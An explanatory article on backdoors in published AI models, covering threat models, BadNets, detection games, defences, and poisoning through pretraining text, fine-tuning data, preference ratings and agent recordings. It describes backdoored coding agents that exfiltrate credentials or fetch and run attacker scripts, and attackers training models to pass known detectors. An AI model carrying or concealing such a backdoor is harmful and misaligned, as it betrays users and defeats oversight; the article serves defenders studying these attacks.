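# Backdoors in published AI models: what the attacker controls and what a defender can observe

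## What a backdoored model is and how it reaches its users

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or condition, called the trigger. On every other input, the model behaves as its users expect. Security researchers also call a backdoor a trojan, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses the two words interchangeably. Its glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since a backdoor that activated often would make users suspicious.

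Several kinds of attacker could plant a backdoor. Here, the attacker is a model provider who runs the whole training process and then publishes the model for others to download. This supply-chain attacker never has to break into anyone's computer, because users install the backdoor when they install the model.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model consists of weights and code. The weights, or parameters, are large tables of numbers, and the code uses them to turn an input into an output, as Microsoft explains in its account of language-model backdoors. Training sets the numbers. It starts from training data, a collection of examples, and adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. The loss, also called the training objective, is a formula that scores how far the model's outputs lie from the wanted ones. For an image classifier F with weights Θ, example images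 xᵢ and correct labels zᵢ, the trained weights are

Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

or in words, the weights with the smallest total loss L over all the examples. The developer's good intentions appear nowhere in this expression. Whoever chooses the examples and the loss largely chooses the behaviour.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text gives it general knowledge of language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example inputs paired with the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers, so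 customers can only send inputs and read outputs.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

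The baseline distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution is the behaviour the attacker wants. For example, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) that works normally until it encounters a certain comment in a piece of code. It then issues a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker.

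Trained models follow the definition only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the target behaviour too.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it does the same. Suppose an attacker publishes a backdoored model and keeps a clean twin, trained in the same way but without the backdoor. Invented but realistic figures might look like this:

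| | Clean twin | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks solved, of 1,000 | 702 | 700 |
| Target behaviour on 200 clean inputs | 0 | 0 (FTR 0%) |
| Target behaviour on the same 200 inputs with the trigger added | 0 | 198 (ASR 99%) |

The benchmark scores differ by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice because the sampling error of a score near 70% on 1,000 tasks is about 1.4 points. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help, because the score measures only the baseline branch as long as no task contains the trigger. The FTR is also uncertain, since zero cases in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

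A user who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor cannot compute its ASR without knowing the trigger, or its FTR without knowing the target behaviour. Researchers can report both because they planted the backdoor themselves. The figures also depend on what counts as success. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that aim at one chosen label from attacks that aim at any wrong label. For free text, it allows a graded score between 0 and 1, for instance for how insulting a reply is. An attack with an ASR of 90% under one of these rules may be much weaker than an attack with the same ASR under another.

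A backdoored model does not automatically perform well on clean inputs. The backdoored agents of Zhan and colleagues had an attack success rate of 100% before any further training, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, solved only 6.7% of the tasks in a standard software-engineering benchmark, compared with 33.7% for the clean model it was trained from. The backdoor may not have caused the drop, since a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0% to 4.3%, and the training examples probably account for much of both changes. A user who had the original 30-billion-parameter model would still have noticed the drop immediately, but users of a newly published model rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

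### BadNets and the outsourced model

The supply-chain version of the attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first neural network trojan, a malicious payload embedded in a network's weights in 2013 and activated by a trigger sequence. Gu and colleagues added a realistic commercial setting, in which training a large network was expensive, so users sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished model and adapted it.

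In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, the user specifies the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and the trainer sends back weights. The user then measures the model's accuracy on a private set of test images and accepts it if the score reaches an agreed level. The user would notice a second network added to detect the trigger, so a dishonest trainer has to find weights that make the specified architecture both do the job and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by adding triggered images with false labels to the training data and training as usual. In some runs the training did not converge until they changed its settings, which a trainer can do but an outsider who can only slip examples into someone else's data cannot.

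Their first experiment used small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original images. In one version of the attack, the attacker wanted the network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. It misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for an honest network, so it would have done very slightly better on the user's acceptance test.

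Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on a harder task, detecting traffic signs. They used 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately could have caught. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit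 sign with 95% confidence.

The last experiment is the most relevant to published models. A user downloads the backdoored US network and retrains it on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. As was common practice, the user keeps the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrains only the last three. The resulting Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a US network without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, even though the user's data didn't contain the trigger.

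The backdoor had also become weaker. Gu and colleagues had noticed three groups of neurons in the US network that were active only when the trigger was present, and they tried multiplying the weights leading into those neurons before release. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% loss reported in the paper's abstract matches the gap between this strengthened version and a network without the backdoor on the same triggered images. Without the strengthening, the gap was about 9 points. The test also favored the attacker, because the retraining never changed the layers containing those neurons. In later work on language models, further training often lowers the ASR without bringing it to zero.

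Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained models. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 networks. Entries could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could check their download. Twenty-two of the linked entries had no hash. One model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. The file had probably been updated innocently, but one substituted by an attacker would have attracted no more attention. Even a matching hash only confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, so it offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

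*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can backdoor a model just by adding a few examples to its training set, without knowing the model or the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. One of the triggers was an ordinary pair of reading glasses. Such an attacker has to leave the training to the victim and can't ensure that the backdoor works, whereas a supply-chain attacker can measure the ASR before release and start again if it is too low.

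### Three threats that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as exploiting bugs in models that nobody tampered with. The attacker has to search for an alteration that fools the network, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses a convenient trigger first and trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if the problem of adversarial examples were solved. Their reason, which still holds, was that neural networks are meant to recognise features of the input and treat them specially.

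Prompt injection attacks a language model through its text input. An application typically joins its own instructions to text from less trusted sources, such as a web page or an email, and the attacker writes instructions into that text in the hope that the model will obey them. The attack does not change the weights, and the same text may work on many models. A backdoor trigger can arrive the same way, since Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who places the trigger in a repository file that the agent will read. But a trigger need not contain any instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could pass it as a harmless comment, because only the weights of one model and its descendants link the trigger to the behavior the attacker wants.

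A model's files can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft describes how an attacker hides program code in the files or their metadata, which runs on the user's machine when the model is loaded. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against this attack. They look for malicious code, and a learned backdoor contains none, so a model can pass the scan and still have a backdoor.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

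Training a large language model is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to build on one that someone else has published. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this gives an economic advantage to attackers, who can reach many downstream users by compromising a single popular model. A recent commercial product, which is not alleged to contain a backdoor, shows how a published model can reach users through another company.

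In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a widely used AI coding tool, released a model named Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared candidate base models on how well they predicted its internal code, their coding knowledge, and their ability to track a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, added a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

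These are sensible ways to choose a base model, but they all measure ability, so a backdoor that leaves ability on clean inputs intact would not have changed the ranking. The backdoor may or may not have survived the training that followed. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute, but we can't tell from that share how much of the original behaviour remains.

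Cursor confirmed the origin of Composer 2's base model only after users spotted references to Kimi and asked about them, so anyone assessing Composer 2 at its launch could easily have missed that a second company had trained the underlying weights. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on the same saved set of weights, the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the Cursor tool has since been renamed Grok Build.

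## Stating what the attacker controls and what the defender can observe

To check Composer 2 for a backdoor at its launch, someone would first have had to work out who could have changed its weights and how much of the model an outsider could see. A customer could only send it code and read the replies, while Cursor held the weights of both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 and could have inspected them.

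A threat model states what the attacker controls, what the defender can observe, and what each knows about the other. The defender should write it before running any tests, because after a clean result it is tempting to describe an attacker that those tests could have caught.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker supplies some of the training data, and the victim trains the model, as in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack and in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of language-model backdoors. NIST's terminology guide also describes more restricted attackers, who can alter an example but not its label.

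An attacker who publishes an entire dataset controls all of the data, but whoever trains on it chooses the architecture and the loss. An attacker who also runs the training controls the objective, and can add a loss term that rewards the target behaviour directly or penalises whatever a known detector measures. An attacker with access to the weights can also edit the model without training it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) does this to trained image classifiers by hiding a small structured change under random noise in the final layers.

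Lastly, the attacker may control the files shipped with the model, which often include code that defines the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in this code, for instance in a malicious activation function (the formula a neuron applies to its input). The report covers a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

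This list still omits the random numbers used in training, for example to set the starting weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that for some simple networks, an attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and plant a backdoor by tampering only with these numbers. A threat model that covers only data and loss would omit this attack.

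The supply-chain attacker has all of these powers until release and loses them afterwards. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes the model and then has no control over how users modify or check it. But a trigger still has to reach the model. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control of test inputs as well as training data, so the threat model should specify how an attacker could get the trigger into the model's input, unless the trigger occurs without the attacker's help, as a date does.

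### What the defender observes

A defender with the least access sees only text outputs. Some services also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. With these, a defender can sometimes see that a strange reply was nearly as likely as the one the model gave.

A defender who holds the weights can do much more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) notes that they can inspect activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input), compute gradients (how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly) and fine-tune the model. A trusted reference model also helps. The detector in *BackFlush* (2026), for instance, takes a clean model, the suspect model and a set of probes as inputs. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models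 and when the defender had a set of reference models.

Few defenders see the training data and logs. TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations that get a model from a vendor or a public repository often know little about how it was trained. If the provider is the attacker, any data and logs it supplies are of little use unless the defender can rerun some of the training or an independent party kept the records.

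Researchers often shorten these descriptions to "black-box" and "white-box" access, but they define the terms differently. A company that has downloaded a model's weights without its training data has white-box access under the definition in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), would call the same access grey-box, because their white-box defender also has the training data. In NIST's guide, the terms describe what the attacker knows. It is therefore safer to list what the attacker controls and what the defender can observe.

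In the table below, the columns show what the attacker controls and the rows show what the defender can observe. Each row adds checks to those in the rows above it. Levels of control that allow much the same checks share a column.

| The defender observes | Attacker supplied some or all of the data | Attacker also set the objective or edited the weights | Attacker also wrote the shipped files |
|---|---|---|---|
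| Text outputs | Send varied prompts and judge the replies | Same prompts, though the attacker may have trained the model to pass similar ones | Same prompts, with the code that runs the model out of sight |
| Outputs with token probabilities | Look for replies that are oddly likely after unrelated prompts | Same search, which the attacker could have tried before release | Same search, if the code returns the true probabilities |
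| Weights | Search for triggers, study activations, fine-tune on clean data | Same methods, which the attacker could also have tried | Read the code and run the weights in a trusted copy of the architecture |
| Weights and a trusted reference model | Compare weights and replies with the reference | Same comparison, which may also expose a direct edit | Compare the code with the reference model's code |
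| Training data and logs as well | Find poisoned examples, remove them and retrain | Repeat the training and compare, since the data may contain no poison | Check that the logged code matches the shipped code |

When an attacker controls more, a defender can usually still run the same checks, but a clean result is less reassuring. An attacker who publishes the model can measure the attack success rate, run every public detector on the finished model, and release it only once it passes them.

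### Detection as a guessing game

Choudhary and colleagues, building on Goldwasser and colleagues, define detection as a game. A challenger takes a clean model f and tosses a fair coin. If the coin gives b = 0, the defender receives f. If it gives b = 1, the challenger runs the attack on f and hands over the backdoored model instead. The defender examines the model, using whatever access the threat model allows, and answers with a guess b′. The defender's advantage is

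Adv = |2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1|

A defender who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. One who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A defender who is always wrong also has an advantage of 1, because reversing every answer would make them all correct.

Let d be the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and a the share of clean models that it flags. The detector is right with probability ½d + ½(1 − a), so its advantage is |d − a|. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its advantage is 0 because d and a are both 1.

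Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors against their own attack and measured a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time. They call an attack undetectable only if the advantage of every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented, shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider. This requires a proof because no experiment can establish it.

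The access that the game gives the defender determines which defenders a result applies to. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a defender who holds the full model can run every test available to someone who can only query it. A proof that detection fails even with the weights therefore also applies to the query-only defender, but that defender cannot use a detector that works by reading the weights.

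TrojAI's organisers built test rounds that mixed clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. The results of such a contest depend partly on where the clean models come from. If they differ from the backdoored models in some incidental way, such as their training settings, a detector can score well by recognising that difference.

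Choudhary and colleagues call a model clean if it does its intended task and no attacker has planted a trigger that works on it. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models can also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, that an attacker could exploit like triggers. They call these shortcuts natural trojans. A detector that flags such a model loses the round, although the user may well want to know about the weakness.

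Finally, the fair coin gives half the models a backdoor, which is probably far more than in practice. Suppose that one published model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Its advantage is 0.85, yet fewer than 2% of the models it flags would have a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 clean ones.

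### What each side knows about the other

In Choudhary and colleagues' game, the defender knows how the attack works in general and what kind of data the model handles, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* instead assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. That assumption is reasonable for studying how to remove a backdoor, but someone who has just downloaded a model would first have to find the trigger.

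In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but not the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same aim and a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which also weakens the original backdoor. A defender who guessed the wrong aim might train out the wrong behaviour.

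The attacker can read the published defences and usually run them, since about 80% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed came with source code. An adaptive attacker is one who designs around a known defence. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a trigger that survives it.

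The attacker should not know the user's private test set or fine-tuning data. This secrecy is easy to lose, since a provider that hosts the model can read every test prompt a customer sends. The attacker can also guess roughly what the data contains, because whoever downloads a coding model will probably test and fine-tune it on code.

### Defences built for different defenders

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and another 33% change the training process. Many also need resources such as additional models or clean examples from the original training set, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. Only about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker. More than 73% test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small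 images.

The reviewers then ran 15 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network architectures and three image datasets. On ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, only Metasift worked well. It kept the attack success rate at or below 1%, with accuracy on clean images of roughly 66–80%. But Metasift works on the dataset before training, so someone who downloads a finished model without its data cannot use it. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, it left average clean accuracy at only 9–13%, which shows that a defence can fail when only the dataset changes and the defender's access stays the same. Abad and colleagues probably underestimated some of the methods, because they used each defence's default settings. They also tested only image models, so their figures do not carry over to language models.

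*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who trains the model on someone else's data. The defender adds a small side branch to the network, encourages it to learn the link between trigger and label during training, and then discards it. The attacker can change the data but knows nothing about the architecture or the loss, and the paper excludes attacks that require control of the training. These assumptions don't hold for a downloaded model, which has already been trained, possibly by the attacker.

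*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) allows for a supply-chain attacker. The defender holds the weights and a small clean dataset drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For each class, the defender calculates the smallest change to the network's last internal representation that would push every clean example into that class. An unusually small change suggests that the attacker has planted a backdoor targeting that class. The defender then fine-tunes the model to keep its correct answers even when that change is applied.

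This works for image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. The method's guarantee that such a change exists requires, among other things, at least as many dimensions in the representation as classes. Many language models would fail this condition if each token counted as a class, since they have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. The user of a language model would also struggle to sample from its training distribution, which the provider may never have described.

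*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method that needs only a language model's text outputs. The defender repeatedly feeds the model's replies back to it as prompts, expecting the conversation to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning. The method exposed backdoors in five of six models, although only 19.2% of the 120 pairings of model and starting prompt led to a correct detection. The defender still had to recognise malicious output, which was easy in this experiment because the planted backdoors printed explicit malicious strings. A subtle flaw in generated code would be much harder to spot. Hasan and Hossain planted the backdoors through fine-tuning examples, but an attacker who controls the training objective could try to train the model not to drift this way.

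A user with more access than a method requires can still run it, so anyone who downloads a model can try Hasan and Hossain's test. Abad and colleagues warn against assuming that a defence that stops a sophisticated attack will also stop a simple one. In their experiments, one defence left the basic BadNets attack with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

### A company downloads a coding model

Suppose a company wants to use an open-weight coding model as an agent on its own servers. The publisher says it fine-tuned the model from another organisation's open-weight base model. Before testing anything, the company writes down the following.

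| Question | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | The publisher, or someone inside it |
| What did the attacker control? | The fine-tuning data, the objective, the weights and the shipped files |
| What can the attacker do after release? | Put text into public packages and web pages that the agent may read |
| What can the company observe? | Text, token probabilities, weights, activations and the shipped code |
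| Does it have a trusted reference? | Only in part: the base model, which it has not checked |
| Does it have the training data and logs? | No |
| What does the attacker probably know? | Published defences, public coding benchmarks, and that users will fine-tune on code |
| What does the attacker not know? | The company's private test tasks and its own repositories |
| What does the company not know? | Whether there is a backdoor, and its trigger and target behaviour |
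| Which behaviour would do the most harm? | Sending out credentials, or writing code with a hidden security flaw |

These entries put the company in the "Weights" row and the right-hand column of the earlier table. The company can test the model with prompts, search for triggers, study the activations and fine-tune the model. It should also read the shipped code, or run the weights in an implementation it trusts. It cannot look for poisoned examples or repeat the training, so it cannot use Metasift or the method of Zhu and colleagues.

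A difference between the fine-tuned model and its base model is weak evidence of a backdoor, because honest fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network. Comparing the two would also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model and survived the fine-tuning. To cover that case, the company would need to add the base model's developer to the first line of its table.

If the company rented the same model through the publisher's online service, it could not run most of these checks. It would see only the model's output text and perhaps token probabilities, while the publisher could read the company's private test tasks as they arrived. The publisher could also replace the model after the tests. With a local copy, the company can record a hash of every file it tested and confirm that it deploys the same files.

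## How a backdoor can be planted through the training data

The company in the example above knows that the publisher fine-tuned the model, but it has never seen the training data. That data could have been enough to plant a backdoor, even if the publisher used an ordinary loss and never edited the weights directly.

### How poisoned examples create a condition

The attacker takes inputs that contain the trigger T and pairs each one with the target behaviour. These poisoned examples join a larger set of ordinary ones, and training minimises the total loss as usual. That total now has two parts:

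L(Θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(F(x; Θ), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(F(x with T; Θ), y_target)

The first sum is small only if the model behaves normally on clean inputs, and the second only if it shows the target behaviour on triggered ones. Weights that make both sums small have a lower total loss than weights that make only one small, so ordinary training moves towards them. For a language model, the loss ℓ on one example is −log p(y | x), which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the wanted reply.

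A model comes to rely on the trigger because doing so lowers its training loss. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains 100 similar harmful requests. Fifty end with the trigger and are followed by a helpful answer, and the other fifty lack it and are followed by a refusal. Nothing else separates the two groups. If we treat the reply as a single choice between answering and refusing, a model that ignores the trigger does best by giving each option a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per example. A model that uses the trigger can bring the loss close to zero. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning data built this way, with one refused request for every answered one.

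Clean examples can also narrow the condition that triggers a backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE trained models to repair vulnerable code and to insert an extra, harmless line only if the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style rather than from a secret word. AISLE also included clean examples from other C projects and other operating-system kernels, so that C code in general would not trigger the backdoor.

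In altered-label poisoning, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. Gu and colleagues labelled stop signs bearing a yellow square as speed-limit signs, an error that anyone looking through the images could have spotted. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker would add the yellow square only to genuine speed-limit signs and, after training, show the network a stop sign with the same square. This is harder because the network can learn to recognise speed-limit signs without the square. The attacker may therefore distort the images slightly to make their ordinary features less useful than the square for recognising the sign. A language model has no fixed set of labels, but a poisoned reply in its training data can likewise be either plainly wrong or acceptable to a reviewer.

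### Web text used in pretraining

Developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, so an outsider can add to it by publishing something there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can do this without owning a website, by posting text on other people's pages through public discussion interfaces. The paper also introduced HalfLife, a method for estimating whether such text survives crawling and later filtering.

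Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

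The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

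A second experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples used for one weight update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

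Both behaviours are simple, and these experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a finished assistant. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But that training directly contradicted the backdoor, and a defender who did not know the target behaviour would have no reason to choose it.

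Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole process of building an agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then gave each model clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which turned it into an agent that works by issuing commands. The target behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the backdoor can do new things without further changes to the model.

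The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some demonstrated the behaviour through an invented conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others looked like changelogs, forum answers or notes on a code change, and stated in passing that the trigger calls for the command. One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

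The table gives the results after all stages of training, with poison at 0.1%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Poison and model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Declared, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| Declared, 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Demonstrated, 4 billion | 3.2% | 0.0% |

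These figures are much higher than the chance of success in a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and every prompt equally vulnerable, 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. It therefore suits assessments of risk over a long deployment, but a defender who tried the right trigger once could easily see no effect. On ordinary command-line prompts, the poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of samples. Their scores on general benchmarks after pretraining were within one percentage point of those of clean models.

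Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a pattern of response, which later clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach it a supposed fact that it can still use once it has become an agent. They did not test this explanation directly. Declarations may also work better only in this kind of attack. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of training meant to reduce misaligned behaviour, found that documents with examples of the behaviour worked better than documents that only described it, though the descriptive documents contained fewer tokens (140 million compared with 262 million).

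Hu and colleagues' main experiments used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they used about 500,000, judging by their figure of 2,500 for a rate 200 times lower. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, but this was a single run. A quarter as many successes would have been hard to distinguish from none, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%. These low rates show that some of the backdoor can survive, but they provide little evidence of how the attack success rate depends on the number of poisoned documents.

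Just after pretraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was low because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used for requests. It rose during the clean supervised fine-tuning that taught them the format. Testing the base model with agent prompts could therefore have missed a backdoor that would appear in the finished agent.

### Fine-tuning examples and preference ratings

Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors or download them from public collections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger was present. They varied the size of the dataset, n, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, together with the number of poisoned examples, β, and fitted this formula to the results:

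ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives an attack success rate of 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for a dataset of 100,000. Three or four more poisoned examples would offset the hundredfold increase in data. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same measurements, so this one should not be used far outside the tested range.

Training settings could matter more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They needed 20 poisoned examples for an ASR above 80% at the highest learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), and 90 at one sixteenth of that rate. An outsider who contributes examples to someone else's dataset has to guess these settings.

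Backdoors are more dangerous in coding agents because the agents' output can include commands that run on the user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that attackers can use poisoned datasets and model checkpoints to make coding agents run malicious code.

Human preference ratings offer a less direct route. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they prefer. For a prompt x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, the reward model r has the loss

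−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. An attacker who rates replies can prefer the harmful one whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The reward model then learns to score harmful replies highly in that condition, and reinforcement learning passes the preference on to the language model. Souly and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr that poisoned a reward model's data in this way. They also cite successful attacks on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Someone who downloads the finished language model normally receives neither the ratings nor the reward model.

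### Recorded agent runs

Developers also train agents on recordings of earlier runs, which list what an agent saw and did at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such recordings in two ways. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers using software tools, and WebArena, in which an agent carries out tasks on websites. The target behaviour in both benchmarks was to send private information to the attacker's server while continuing with the task.

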